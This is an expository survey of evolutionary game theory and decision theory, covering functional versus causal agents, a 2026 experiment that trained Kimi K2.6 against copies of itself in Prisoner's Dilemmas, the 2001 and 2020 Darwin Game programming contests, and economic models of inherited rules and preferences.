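Functional agents lose the contest even though they can read everyone's code. *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* (2011), by the puzzle's author, explains that the puzzle judged them by their long-run share but had them care only about their immediate children. Admitting a free rider gives an agent more children now, but those children grow up among more free riders. If the agents cared about distant descendants, they would cooperate only when both other players were functional.

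Under that strict rule, defectors always have 2 children and functional agents average 2 + 4f², so functional agents take over. When functional agents are half the population, however, the rule reduces their children from 3.5 to 3 each, and defectors' from 3.5 to 2. Suppose every agent plays once per generation and the functional agents choose one rule for good. Starting from an even split, a functional agent has 42 great-grandchildren under the strict rule and 43 under the lenient one. For great-great-grandchildren, the numbers are 203 and 150. An agent who counts only as far as great-grandchildren would narrowly prefer to admit the free riders.

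The strict rule is not always the better one for spreading either. These are the functional agents' leads over defectors in average number of children:

| Functional share | Cooperating with one other functional agent and a defector | Cooperating only in all-functional groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | −0.75 | 2.25 |

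A type would have the best chance of taking over if it tolerated free riders until it reached a quarter of the population and excluded them afterwards. While functional agents are rare, they seldom meet two of their own kind at once, so they gain more from cooperating in pairs than they lose to the third player.

The repair has limits, some of which the author notes. Functional agents would admit free riders again if they expected the game to end soon or discounted the future heavily. Far-sighted functional agents do not always beat CliqueBots, because each type now cooperates only in groups of its own kind and the more common type takes over. The author claims only that the two compete on equal terms. Functional agents have an advantage if the population also contains other agents who would return cooperation, because they can include those agents in their groups and CliqueBots cannot.

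Douglas Knight raised a deeper objection, recorded in the answer key. The author had worked out a functional agent's choice for each possible group and then computed how common the groups would be. But the groups an agent is likely to meet depend on the rule that agents like it follow, so even an agent who cares only about its own children cannot treat the two questions separately. If it chooses as though it were also setting the rule for earlier generations, it compares 6 children in a population that excluded defectors with 3.5 in one that did not. The author agreed that the simple calculation was not enough and compared the case to the driver in the desert, where a person is offered a ride only if he is disposed to pay. It remained unclear how this reasoning would apply to agents in the first round, who have no ancestors.

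One reader suggested that this reasoning could be exploited in the other direction. If the other type were unconditional cooperators, functional agents might keep their own numbers low to have plenty of victims. The author doubted that they could both stay rare and benefit from it, because a functional agent with 8 children among cooperators with nearly 6 each would raise its own type's share of the population and reduce the share of victims.

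According to another comment on the answer key, the agents have the wrong goal even if they count distant descendants. The puzzle's winner depends on the relative numbers of functional agents and others, so the matching goal is to maximize their proportion of the next generation. In this game either correction, counting distant descendants or maximizing proportion, leads to the same result, but the commenter thought that simple variants would need both. One such variant is the two-player game with hidden types, where functional agents that cooperate gain in absolute numbers but lose in proportion, however many generations they consider.

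### Training a language model against its copies

In 2026, researchers tested whether a training process with the same structure would push a language model towards causal decision theory. They had Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas against other instances of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, or 10 in some versions, and the cooperator loses 1.

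Kimi reliably recognised the game even though the 32 training prompts never use words such as "prisoner" or "defect". In one prompt, two market stalls each decide whether to hold or slash their prices. In another, each instance names an animal, and the score depends only on the first letter.

At each step, the researchers sampled 16 answers to a prompt, each with its reasoning. They graded each answer by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15, then strengthened or weakened it according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. Suppose 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect, with a temptation payoff of 2 points. Each cooperator earns 11 points from the other cooperators and loses 4 to the defectors, for an average of 0.47, while each defector averages 1.6. The difference is 17/15, or about 1.13, however the 16 answers split between cooperating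 and defecting. Causal agents likewise had a constant lead over hidden evidential cooperators.

The group's average grade in such a prompt equals the fraction of answers that cooperate, so strengthening the above-average answers, which defect, lowers the average. The behaviour converged after 70 training steps. On the market-stall prompt, the model at first argued that an identical copy would make the same choice and held its price. In a sample from the last step, it noted that the copy would reason identically, concluded that both would slash their prices, and slashed its own.

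The change extended beyond the games. Across 1,000 samples of an open question about which decision theory is correct, Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory. Kimi also answered 130 questions from a benchmark that measures whether a model's answers agree with the evidential theory, the causal theory, both or neither. On 24 of them, it went from agreeing only with the evidential theory to agreeing only with the causal one, and on 2 it went the other way. The net change of 22 questions is about 32% of those on which it had agreed only with the evidential theory. Only 3 of the 24 were Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies, and 7 involved a predictor, as in Newcomb's problem.

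Kimi's new opinion depended on how the question was worded. Before training, it answered "no" all 20 times when asked whether cooperating against a twin is irrational, and afterwards it answered "yes" 18 times. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum where most users favour cooperating against a twin, recommends irrational behaviour in that case, Kimi answered "no" all 20 times both before and after training.

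The grading resembles selection among hidden types. An answer becomes more common by earning more than the others in its group, and a defector benefits from the cooperators without being told apart from them. Both processes also need variation. If all 16 answers cooperate, none earns more than average, so training changes nothing.

In the population models, however, a type is a procedure that an agent passes on unchanged. In the experiment, the competing answers all come from one set of weights, so strengthening one line of reasoning also changes how the model answers other questions. This is why the result could extend to Newcomb's problem, which was not in the training.

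Training also lacks the population model's floor at one half. Evidential agents in that model know their own share of the population and stop cooperating when it falls too low, which ends selection against them. Kimi's cooperative answers mostly assumed that a copy with the same weights would make the same choice, even though samples from the same model were choosing differently. When the model cooperates 90% of the time, two independent samples disagree in 18% of pairs. An evidential agent that knew exactly how often it cooperates would learn nothing about its copy from its own choice, so it would defect. The cooperative answers did not take this into account, so training could keep making them less frequent even after they had become rare.

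The researchers graded every answer against the whole group, so cooperators could not come out ahead through lucky pairings. If the researchers had scored answers in separate pairs, two cooperators might have been paired with each other and two defectors with each other, and the cooperators would have scored higher. Such sorting also helps cooperators in the population models, but there it has to happen regularly.

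The experiment demonstrates the effect in a simplified setting. Companies are unlikely to train models on bare Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies, and the researchers expect ordinary multi-agent training to push models towards causal reasoning more weakly and noisily, though there may be much more of it. They also think other training could easily override the effect. One reader who favours functional theories thought these theories should probably recommend defecting in this setting too. If so, defection in the games alone would not show that Kimi had adopted causal reasoning, and the abstract questions are better evidence.

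One defence would be to have the model choose the policy it would want every copy to follow and then carry it out. With a temptation of 2 points, that policy is to cooperate every time, so training has no defecting answers to strengthen. The researchers point out that this fails when the temptation is higher. If a defector gets 4 points from a cooperator, copies that each cooperate with probability p average 3p − 2p² points, which is highest at p = 3/4. The best shared policy then includes defecting a quarter of the time, and the grading rewards the defecting answers. They suggest giving the model an outside source of random numbers, so that it can follow the mixed policy without generating the randomness itself.

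## The Darwin Game: programs that multiply by their scores

In theory, a clique that cooperates only with its own members can drive out free riders. In 2001, some students tried this in a university class contest between computer programs that multiplied according to their scores. Zvi Mowshowitz, who took part, described this "Darwin Game" from memory in 2017, and members of the LessWrong forum held another in 2020.

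Each entrant submits one program and starts with 100 copies of it in a pool. In every round the copies pair off at random, and each pair plays a game of about a hundred turns. On each turn both programs name a whole number from 0 to 5. If the two numbers add up to 5 or less, each program scores the number it named. Otherwise neither scores. Each program's share of all the points scored in a round becomes its share of the pool in the next, so a program whose copies score 10% above the average grows by 10%.

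If one program names 2 and the other names 3, the pair wastes no points, and if they take turns naming 3, each averages 2.5 points per turn. Two copies of one program follow the same instructions, so they cannot tell which should name 3 first and have to choose at random until their choices differ. Two 2s waste one point and two 3s waste five, so the copies should name 2 more often. A reader of Mowshowitz's account calculated that naming 2 on 69% of these turns is best, and that the pair then loses about 2.24 points on average before the copies differ.

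Each pair plays many turns, so a program that demands too much can score less on later turns, and even a purely selfish program has reason to share. The contests therefore compare ways of responding to a demand more than decision theories. The closest thing to a committed agent is a program that always names 3, and the closest to a causal agent that yields is one that responds by naming 2.

### Attackers, defenders and folders

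Before the class contest, Mowshowitz sorted the programs he expected to meet. Attackers try to take 3 on every turn. Some never give up, while others, which he called bullies, accept an even split if the opponent resists. The remaining serious programs offer an even split from the start and differ in how they treat an attacker. A folder keeps naming 2 and lets the attacker take 3. An equity player lets the attacker outscore it, but holds the attacker below the 2.5 it would have earned by sharing. A defender refuses to fall behind, and a careful player also punishes the attacker harshly. He also expected some entries that made no sense.

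Average scores per turn look like this once a pair has settled down, if attackers recognise and share with their own copies and an equity player facing an attacker alternates 2 and 3 (scores to the row type):

| | against attacker | against defender | against equity player | against folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Defender | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Equity player | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
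| Folder | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Attackers take over a pool of defenders only if they start with more than half of it, and a pool of equity players only if they start with more than 40%. They take over a pool of folders from any starting share, because an attacker always scores 0.5 more than a folder. Attackers that don't recognise their own copies do less damage, because they score nothing against each other. Among folders, they settle at 20% of the pool, as agents who demanded 6 out of 10 did in the one-shot game.

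Folders make the pool more dangerous for everyone else by helping attackers spread. They gain on defenders as long as any attackers remain, just as causal agents gained on agents who always named 5. Once folders exceed five sixths of a pool of folders and defenders, a rare attacker earns more than 2.5 and spreads. If the rest of the pool is equity players instead of defenders, the threshold is two thirds.

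Mowshowitz reached the same worry by considering the rounds in order. Early on, the pool is full of careless programs, and an entrant should take points wherever it can, because a program with a larger share meets itself more often later. Attacking looks bad at this stage, since few opponents fold and finding the ones that do wastes many turns. In the middle rounds, a program has to do well against whatever prospered early. Near the end, only two or three programs are left, and one that lets its rival outscore it will lose. Folding therefore does a program little harm early on but ruins it near the end. Folders rely on other programs to eliminate the attackers, and if even one attacker survives until folders fill the pool, it wins.

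He rejected bullying for a related reason. A bully shares with stubborn opponents and takes points from weak ones, so by the last rounds it has eliminated the opponents it could bully. Defenders seemed to give up too many points, because they score nothing against attackers until they are common enough to affect the makeup of the pool. He entered an equity player that alternated 2 and 3 even against an opponent that kept naming 3.

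### The class contest

About 30 programs played 200 rounds of 102 turns each. A student named David had organized a coalition through the class mailing list. Its members agreed to open with 2, 0, 2, to share with any program that did the same, and to name 3 on every turn against all others.

Everyone started with a score of 100. After one round, the coalition's members had about 98, Mowshowitz and one other entrant had about 109, and a program that always named 3 was doing especially badly. David and two others had about 130. They had sent the signal and shared with the coalition, but also with outsiders.

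The table shows why this worked. A mimic gets 2.5 from every coalition member and every outsider willing to share. A loyal member also gets 2.5 inside the coalition, but gets nothing from a defender and 3 from a folder. If the outsiders are all folders or defenders, loyalty beats mimicry only when more than five sixths of them fold. Few coalitions could count on that in the first round, and Mowshowitz was surprised that the members had not expected the betrayal.

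Mowshowitz estimates that about two more loyal members would have made the coalition large enough to wipe out everyone else. Without them it shrank, slowly at first and then quickly, and soon only his program and the three mimics were left. He expected to win from there, because a mimic playing its own copy lost 3.5 of the 255 available points to the signal, while his program lost only about 1.5 to its random opening. His program lost ground anyway, and he suspects a bug or a small weakness in its first few turns. When the game ended, David was fourth and one of the other two mimics had won.

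### Ninety-nine per cent the same pool

Another reader calculated how close such a contest can be. The pool contains a coalition and two kinds of cooperator. Capitulators soon settle into naming 2 against the coalition, and retaliators soon settle into naming 3. These starting shares gave the following results:

| Coalition | Capitulators | Retaliators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 31% | 41% | Coalition takes over |
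| 28% | 30% | 42% | Coalition dies out |
| 18% | 46% | 36% | Coalition takes over |
| 18% | 45% | 37% | Coalition dies out |

This is a threshold case. The threshold is a single share when there are two types, but a line across the triangle of possible mixtures when there are three. Here, switching one program in a hundred from one kind of cooperator to the other moves the pool across that line.

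The coalition doesn't grow at first even when it is going to win. From the first mixture, the settled scores give it 1.63 per turn, against 1.8 for retaliators and 2.36 for capitulators. It shrinks for about fifteen rounds, to roughly 7% of the pool. Meanwhile the capitulators gain on the retaliators, and the coalition gets 3 from each capitulator it meets. By the time it reaches its low point, there are enough of them for it to recover, and then it takes everything. If the capitulators start slightly rarer, the coalition withers before they are common enough to feed it. (Settled scores alone put the tipping point between 29% and 30% capitulators. The reader's version, which also allowed for the time each program takes to settle, put it one point higher.)

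While the coalition exists, capitulating scores more than retaliating in every round, so an entrant who wants points now should capitulate. Mowshowitz drew the same lesson from the class contest. The coalition would have won if enough players had named more 2s against it, as each had reason to.

### Clones that could check each other's code

Mowshowitz guessed that if the same students had played again, they would not have trusted each other enough to form a coalition. He thought most would have entered cooperative programs, some would have been tempted to enter programs that fold, and a well-designed bully program might have survived long enough to win.

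The 2020 entrants could read his account beforehand, and they formed a coalition anyway. In *The Darwin Game* (2020), the LessWrong user lsusr announced a contest with three changes. Copies of the same program would automatically get 2.5 per turn from each other. Programs would know which round it was. They could also read an opponent's source code, so a coalition could check what its members had submitted.

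A user called Vanilla_cabs designed a program, CloneBot, that checked whether an opponent's code matched its own and, if it did, shared with it from the first turn. Against outsiders, the clones would often back down until round 10 when an opponent held out for 3, then become steadily greedier until round 60. Each participant could add a private section of code that would run only from round 90, when the outsiders were expected to be eliminated and the clones would compete with each other. The plan needed at least six participants, and ten joined.

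A user called Measure objected that everyone would rather the coalition did not exist, but would want to join if it did. Measure also asked the members how surprised they would be if somebody got past the code check. One member estimated a 5% chance of this and a 75% chance that a clone would win.

Multicore, who had joined the coalition, did get past it with a character that the checking code treated as the end of a line but Python did not. Putting this character inside a comment made a different program, EarlyBirdMimicBot, look like a clone. It shared with the clones and kept sharing with outsiders, much as David's program had. In the early rounds it also gave in to persistent attackers, but it stopped doing so later.

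One of the other nine members submitted nothing, so eight clones entered a pool of 54 programs. They started as 15% of the pool, well short of the 40% to 50% that attackers need among equity players or defenders. They did well early because they shared perfectly with each other from the first turn. But as they became greedier, they lost more against opponents that did not give in, and all eight were eliminated between rounds 43 and 49, about forty rounds before their truce was due to end.

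MeasureBot, Measure's entry, led for the first twenty rounds. One opponent, AbstractSpyTreeBot, predicted other programs' moves by running their code. When it ran MeasureBot's code, that code altered AbstractSpyTreeBot so that it would name 0 for the rest of the match, and MeasureBot then named 5. This trick probably mattered less than it sounds, since AbstractSpyTreeBot made up only about one in fifty opponents at the start. MeasureBot was also good at taking points from the simple programs that lsusr had added to the pool.

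EarlyBirdMimicBot passed it between rounds 21 and 40 and never lost the lead. Its last rival, entered by a user called Insub, was eliminated in round 1208. Insub's program used a short rule. If the two programs' last numbers added up to 5, it named its opponent's last number. Otherwise it chose with equal probability between the larger of the two numbers and 5 minus that number. Mowshowitz's entry, which was nearly as simple, came third.

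Commenting on the result in *The Darwin Game*, Mowshowitz explained why an early lead was hard to overturn. By the late rounds every surviving program shared with every other, but different programs still lost a few points before they coordinated, while copies of the same program lost none. Suppose two programs each lose 1 point out of 250 whenever they meet. If one has 60% of the pool, it loses 0.4 per match on average and the other loses 0.6. The larger program gains only about 0.08% per round on the smaller, but the gap widens as its share grows. This is another case with a threshold, here at one half, and the automatic sharing that lsusr had introduced made the threshold sharper.

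### The same programs in a broken game

The result above came from the third attempt to run the contest. In an earlier run, two errors in lsusr's engine gave each program its own last number as the opponent's and always set the round number to 0. lsusr finished this run too, as *The Mutant Game* (2020). lsusr also completed a separate rerun that left out AbstractSpyTreeBot by mistake.

| Run | Early leader | Outsiders and clones | Finish |
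|---|---|---|---|
| Official | MeasureBot | All clones dead by round 49 | EarlyBirdMimicBot alone after round 1208 |
| Without the simulator | MeasureBot | All clones dead by round 60 | EarlyBirdMimicBot first, three outsiders still alive at round 500 |
| With both engine errors | The clones | All outsiders dead by round 46 | One clone alone after round 245 |

MeasureBot led early even without the simulator to exploit, which supports the view that its skill against simple programs mattered more. The simulator's absence did change the order behind the winner, with Mowshowitz's program second and MeasureBot third, while Insub's died in round 254. According to a commenter on *The Darwin Game*, the ranking may also have depended on match length. Mowshowitz's program sometimes opened with 2, which loses no points over 100 turns because each side gets the 3 equally often, but would have lost it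 a point over 101.

The rerun also gave folding a fair trial, through one of lsusr's own programs that always named 2. It did very well at first. Multicore, commenting on *The Darwin Game*, attributed this to the many attackers and erratic programs in the pool, against which 2 was a safe choice, and added that too many programs like it would have helped the attackers later. The program died out in round 43 of the rerun, compared with round 28 of the official run. A program that always named 3 did worse, dying out in round 8 of the official run. Automatic sharing gave it 2.5 from its own copies, but too many of the other entries didn't fold.

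The engine errors turned the game in the clones' favor. Outsiders that tried to match or complement their opponents' moves were acting on false information. Clones didn't need that information when they played each other, because they compared the lengths of their private sections to decide who should name 3 first. Each then repeated its own number, so one got 300 points and the other 200, with none wasted. By round 30 the clones and Multicore's mimic held all but 25 of about 5,400 copies.

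After the outsiders had gone, *The Mutant Game* turned into what lsusr called rock, paper, scissors. Under Vanilla_cabs's published rule, the clone with the shorter private section got the 3 in round 0 if the two lengths differed by an even number, and the clone with the longer section got it if they differed by an odd number. So a program with a 100-character section beats one with 102, which beats one with 101, which beats the one with 100. In a working game the advantage would have switched every round, but the engine was stuck at round 0, so the same clone won each pairing every time.

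Under the replicator equation, equal gains and losses of this kind make the shares cycle forever. Here the shares changed once per round rather than continuously, which makes the swings wider. lsusr also removed any program with two copies or fewer. The clones died out one at a time over the next two hundred rounds, and the mimic died out in round 243. An entry by a user called Taleuntum was the last one left, though its private section, written for the fight after round 90, never ran.

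Before the contest, Taleuntum simulated a pool of eight programs, not all of which were entered. After 160 rounds, EarlyBirdMimicBot and two clones were left with roughly equal shares. That result and the official contest's each came from a single run. After the contest, Mowshowitz listed changes worth trying, including repeating it to see if it always came out the same way, removing lsusr's simple programs, and making copies of a program work out for themselves which should go first. The entrants had written their programs for the opponents they expected, so the field was not a random sample of strategies. Vanilla_cabs had spent a lot of time tuning the clones against attackers, then found fewer attackers in the early pool than expected.

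## General results on when best-responding agents survive

The winner of a Darwin Game depended on which programs people happened to enter. Economists have looked for results that hold across classes of games, and have mostly asked whether only agents who choose best replies, as causal agents do, survive selection.

Their models differ in what an agent passes on to its copies. In some, agents inherit a decision rule, such as a fixed act, a way of forecasting what others will do, or a response to something visible about the opponent. A driver who goes straight because she has locked her wheel is following such a rule. In other models, every agent chooses best replies but agents inherit different goals, so a driver might go straight because she would enjoy winning more than she would mind a crash. Selection still counts only payoffs.

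### Inherited rules: a dominated act that survives

An act is dominated if some other act, or some random mixture of acts, earns more whatever the other players do. A causal agent never chooses a dominated act. Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, give an example in which causal agents still fail to displace a type that always chooses one.

Their game is rock, paper, scissors with a fourth act, D. A win earns 2.35, a draw 1 and a loss 0. A player who chooses D earns 1.1 against rock, paper or scissors, and the opponent earns 0.1. Two D players each earn 0. Choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability earns an average of 1.117 against each of those three acts and 0.1 against D. Both are more than D earns, so D is dominated.

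The population contains D players and "optimisers", who play the best reply to the previous generation's mix of acts. If the optimisers played rock last time, they all play paper now and scissors next. They always make the same choice, so they draw whenever they meet:

| | against D player | against optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| D player | 0 | 1.1 |
| Optimiser | 0.1 | 1 |

Each type can invade the other. The population settles into a stable mixture of half D players and half optimisers, and everyone earns 0.55. In a population of only optimisers, everyone would earn 1.

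Best replies don't guarantee success if the beliefs behind them are wrong. The optimisers are causal agents who expect the population to repeat its last move, and it never does. If each of them chose evenly at random, they would average 1.117 with each other and the D players would die out. A newcomer who could predict the optimisers' next move would beat every one of them and average 1.225 in the mixture.

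A dominated act, D, can survive even without optimisers if each agent inherits a single act and generations are discrete. The shares of rock, paper and scissors then swing more and more widely, until almost everybody plays the same act and earns about 1. D then earns 1.1, which is above average, so its share grows even though another act earns more than twice as much. Samuelson and Zhang showed that D disappears if the shares change continuously.

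Dekel and Scotchmer prove that dominated acts disappear even when the population changes in jumps, provided that agents can inherit any random mixture of acts and the starting population includes every mixture. Any type that sometimes plays D earns less, in every possible population, than the type that plays an even mixture of the other three acts in place of D, so it keeps shrinking relative to that type. Once D is almost gone, the same argument applies to any act that was worth playing only because of D. The acts that remain are the "rationalisable" ones, which a player could choose while believing that everyone else reasons in the same way.

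### Inherited intelligence

In *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, Stahl (1991) treats intelligence as an inherited trait. A "dumb" player always plays one act. A smart-1 player knows how common each kind of dumb player is, and chooses an act that is a best reply to some belief consistent with that. A smart-2 player also knows what the smart-1 players will do, and so on. No player can predict others of her own level. If a player's knowledge leaves several acts open, an inherited ranking decides between them.

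In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defection is rationalisable. Dumb players who defect earn as much as any smart player, so selection removes the dumb cooperators but does not favour smart players over dumb defectors. Stahl concludes that "being right is just as good as being smart". He proves this for any game where the overall mix of acts converges, because no level of smartness then has an advantage.

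Even if the population mix never settles, dumb players can't die out as long as there is a highest level of smartness. If they became very rare, the smart-1 players would have almost no information to act on. Each would fall back on her ranking, play one act, and earn what the dumb player with that act earns, so the smart-1 share would shrink too. The same reasoning applies at each higher level, but the shares can't all shrink at once. If smartness also lowers payoffs, and lowers them more at higher levels, the highest levels die out. A small payoff penalty for thinking likewise kept Abreu and Sethi's stubborn bargainers in the population.

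Stahl also proves that acts that aren't rationalisable disappear. This doesn't contradict the survival of D, because his population starts with dumb players of every kind, whereas the D players above had only optimisers for rivals. If a few agents always played rock, a few always paper and a few always scissors, the simple average of those three types' payoffs would exceed D's payoff by at least 0.017 at every mixture. D would then eventually die out if the shares changed slowly.

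Stahl argues that smart players need not do better if the game keeps changing, because a dumb player could inherit one act for each game. With three acts and ten games, there would be 59,049 kinds of dumb player. He adds that dumb players could sort games into a few classes and lose little by doing so.

Other models assume more about what smart players can do. In a 1991 draft of Banerjee and Weibull's *Evolutionary Selection and Rational Behavior* (1995), as Stahl describes it, smart players take the dumb players' behaviour as fixed and play a Nash equilibrium of the game that remains. Stahl objects that this game may have several equilibria, and that a model should explain how the smart players come to agree on one.

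### Rules that respond to a visible mark

Banerjee and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players*, study players who base their actions on a visible characteristic of their opponent. Earlier writers had built examples in which such discrimination led a population to settle on play that is not a Nash equilibrium, meaning that some player could have earned more by acting differently. Using a general model, Banerjee and Weibull find that these examples are not robust and that selection remains closely tied to Nash equilibrium, though in a slightly more complex form.

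A Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1 shows why such examples are fragile. Suppose everyone wears a green hat, cooperates with people in green hats and defects against everyone else. They all earn 7, and a causal agent without a hat earns 4. But a causal agent with a green hat earns 10, so his type spreads. The hat and the behaviour are separate traits, so a new type can have the hat without cooperating. Topper's functional agents avoided this problem because his causal agents could not improve their disguise.

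*Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (Herold and Kuzmics, 2009) describes a later version of Banerjee and Weibull's model in which stable payoffs must lie in the range spanned by the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such payoff is 4. When a game has several equilibria, visible marks can still affect which one lasts. Banerjee and Weibull find that inefficient equilibria may be weakly stable and efficient ones unstable.

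### Less rational players in a coordination game

Careful reasoning can be a disadvantage when it leads two players to distrust each other. In *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025) study two hunters who get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if neither does. In one setting, if only one hunter cooperates, that hunter gets −1 and the other gets −1.5. They justify the larger penalty by arguing that people would rather be cheated than have a reputation for cheating.

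A fully rational hunter cooperates if she thinks there is more than a two-sevenths chance (about 29%) that the other hunter will. Before acting, each hunter repeatedly revises her belief, taking into account that the other is doing the same. If both start below 29%, these revisions lead them not to cooperate, and they get nothing.

A "procedurally rational" hunter instead imagines trying each act once and picks the one that turned out better. With these payoffs, she rejects cooperation only if her imagined partner fails to cooperate in both trials. If she thinks her partner has a 20% chance of cooperating, she cooperates with probability 1 − 0.8², or 36%. This raises her partner's belief that she will cooperate, which in turn raises her own belief about her partner. From almost any starting beliefs, the two end up cooperating and earning 1, the highest payoff in the game.

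Das Bairagya and Chakraborty average the payoffs over all starting beliefs by computer. They find that fully rational players can never invade a population of these samplers, while samplers can invade a fully rational population for most values of the two penalties. Players who sample each act twice do worse, because they too can get stuck without cooperating.

The result depends on the penalty for letting a partner down. In the ordinary stag hunt, a player who lets her partner down earns 0 or more. A sampler then cooperates only if her one trial of cooperation succeeds, which happens with exactly the probability she assigns to her partner cooperating. She puts that probability at 20%, so she cooperates 20% of the time, and the pair has no tendency to move towards cooperation.

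### Inherited goals: why a small bias pays

In the remaining models everyone chooses best replies given their goals, and selection acts on those goals. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, prove that in almost every game of a broad class, selection does not lead to a population of agents who maximise their own payoffs. The theorem assumes that acts vary continuously, as quantities do, and that payoffs vary smoothly with them. It also assumes that players see each other's goals and play an equilibrium given those goals, and that types with higher payoffs gain share.

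In their main example, each of two players picks a number. With one choice of values, a player who picks x against a rival who picks y earns (15 − y/2 − x)x. The players could be firms deciding how much to produce, where each firm's output lowers the profit on every unit. The best reply is (15 − y/2)/2, so two unbiased players both pick 6 and earn 36. Now suppose one player is overconfident and believes the 15 is 15.75:

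| | Own number | Rival's number | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Bias, if the rival did not react | 6.4 | 6 | 35.84 |
| Bias, with the rival's reaction | 6.4 | 5.9 | 36.16 |

The overconfident player loses 0.16 by picking too high a number, but she gains 0.32 because her rival sees that she will pick a high number and picks a lower one in response. The rival's payoff falls to 34.81.

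The proof depends on how the direct loss and the gain from the rival's reaction change as the bias shrinks. With a bias of 0.075, the loss is 0.0016 and the gain is 0.030. The loss is a hundredth of what it was with a bias ten times as large, but the gain is still about a tenth. The loss shrinks faster because an unbiased player is already at the top of her payoff curve, where the curve is flat. A small enough bias in the right direction therefore raises her payoff unless the rival's reaction has exactly zero effect on it, which happens only in exceptional combinations of games and biases.

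The argument works for many kinds of bias, including altruism, spite and concern for status. It doesn't work in games with only a few discrete actions. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, a slight preference for cooperating doesn't change what a player does. The argument also gives no prediction when a game has a continuum of equilibria, as repeated games often do, because different biases may do better in different equilibria.

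The theorem shows that pure payoff maximisers will not end up as the whole population, but it does not show which goals will prevail. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2005), in *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences*, give conditions under which the population converges on a single bias. The main ones are that any two players have exactly one equilibrium, and that only one bias is left after repeatedly discarding any bias that does worse than some other bias against every remaining rival. In the example that bias is about 0.79. Everyone then picks 6.32 and earns 34.9, less than the 36 they would earn without bias. If a rival's number raised a player's payoff by the same amount instead of lowering it, the population would again become overconfident, but everyone would earn about 104 instead of 100 because each player's higher number would benefit the other.

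### When others can't see the goal

A biased player whose goal is hidden gets no reaction from her rival. Among unbiased players, someone with a hidden bias of 0.75 picks 6.375 and earns 35.86, so her type shrinks. Heifetz and colleagues calculate which bias the population reaches if players see each other's goals in only some of their meetings. With the values above, the results are:

| Meetings in which players see goals | Long-run bias |
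|---|---|
| 100% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.08 |
| 0% | 0 |

Payoff maximisation wins only if players never see each other's goals or if their actions don't affect each other. Biases also persist if players always observe each other's goals but with limited error. Similarly, in Chicken, a rare committed driver could invade however seldom others noticed her commitment.

Players may also try to fake a goal. If faking a signal doesn't lower a player's payoff, everyone ignores signals and the advantage of a bias disappears. Heifetz and colleagues assume that exaggerating a bias lowers a player's payoff in proportion to the square of the exaggeration. When the constant of proportionality is 1, the population ends up overconfident, with a bias of 0.63, and signals a bias of 0.79.

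### Every possible goal

Heifetz and colleagues let a single bias vary in strength. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya let players have any ranking of the outcomes of a game with finitely many acts. They find that when players see each other's goals, a stable population must reach the highest payoff two players can each get by behaving alike.

The proof uses newcomers who are indifferent between all outcomes. Any act is a best response for them, so they can copy the incumbents' behaviour when they meet incumbents and do what is best for both when they meet each other. Among defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they earn 4 from incumbents and 7 from each other, so their lead is 3 times their share of the population. The economist Arthur Robson had earlier compared this kind of recognition to a secret handshake. Such newcomers would also destabilise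 the overconfident population above, because they could pick 6.32 against the incumbents and 5 with each other, which earns 37.5.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya find the opposite when players can't see each other's goals. A hidden goal can't change what anyone else does, so an agent does best by maximising her payoff against the population as it is. Other goals can survive only if they lead to the same actions. Stable behaviour is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma everyone defects. Most of these conclusions also hold if players see goals almost always or almost never.

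Herold and Kuzmics show that the efficiency result no longer holds if an agent's goal can depend on her opponent's goal, so that she can wish some kinds of opponent well and others ill. Any outcome in which everyone behaves alike and earns more than the "minmax" payoff can then be stable. The minmax is the most a player can be sure of getting when the other player is trying to keep her payoff down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 4.

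Suppose the incumbents cooperate with each other half the time, which earns them 5.5 on average, and want to hurt anyone with a different goal, so they defect against strangers. If the newcomers defect in response but cooperate with each other, they earn 4 + 3e, where e is their share of the population, while the incumbents earn 5.5 − 1.5e. The newcomers can spread only if they start above one third of the population. A small group with a secret handshake therefore fails, because the incumbents notice that its members are strangers and punish them.

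Herold and Kuzmics show that goals which ignore the opponent's goal are usually unstable, or stable only in a weak sense. Their result means that behaviour can't be predicted from observability alone, since mutual cooperation, cooperation half the time and many other patterns can all last. Most of these outcomes require players to recognise others almost perfectly, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma an incumbent only has to know that the other player isn't one of her own kind.

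### An arms race in Chicken

Norman (2004), in *Dynamically Stable Preferences*, studies two-act games in which each player has a taste for one of the acts. Each player gets a noisy signal of both players' tastes. When the noise is small, this uncertainty leaves only one equilibrium for each pair of tastes, so a type's payoff is well defined.

Norman describes Chicken as resembling an arms race. With the earlier payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2, going straight earns 2 more than swerving against a driver who swerves, and 2 less against one who goes straight. If each driver's taste for going straight is worth less than 2, the driver with the stronger taste goes straight and the other yields. A newcomer with a slightly stronger taste than everyone else gets 4 against each of them, while they average at most 2 with each other. Her type spreads until a type with a stronger taste displaces it.

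The race changes when tastes pass 2, because a driver with a taste above 2 goes straight whatever the other driver does. These drivers are in effect the committed drivers of the earlier Chicken model, so the same calculation applies. If the shares settle, at least half the drivers have tastes above 2.

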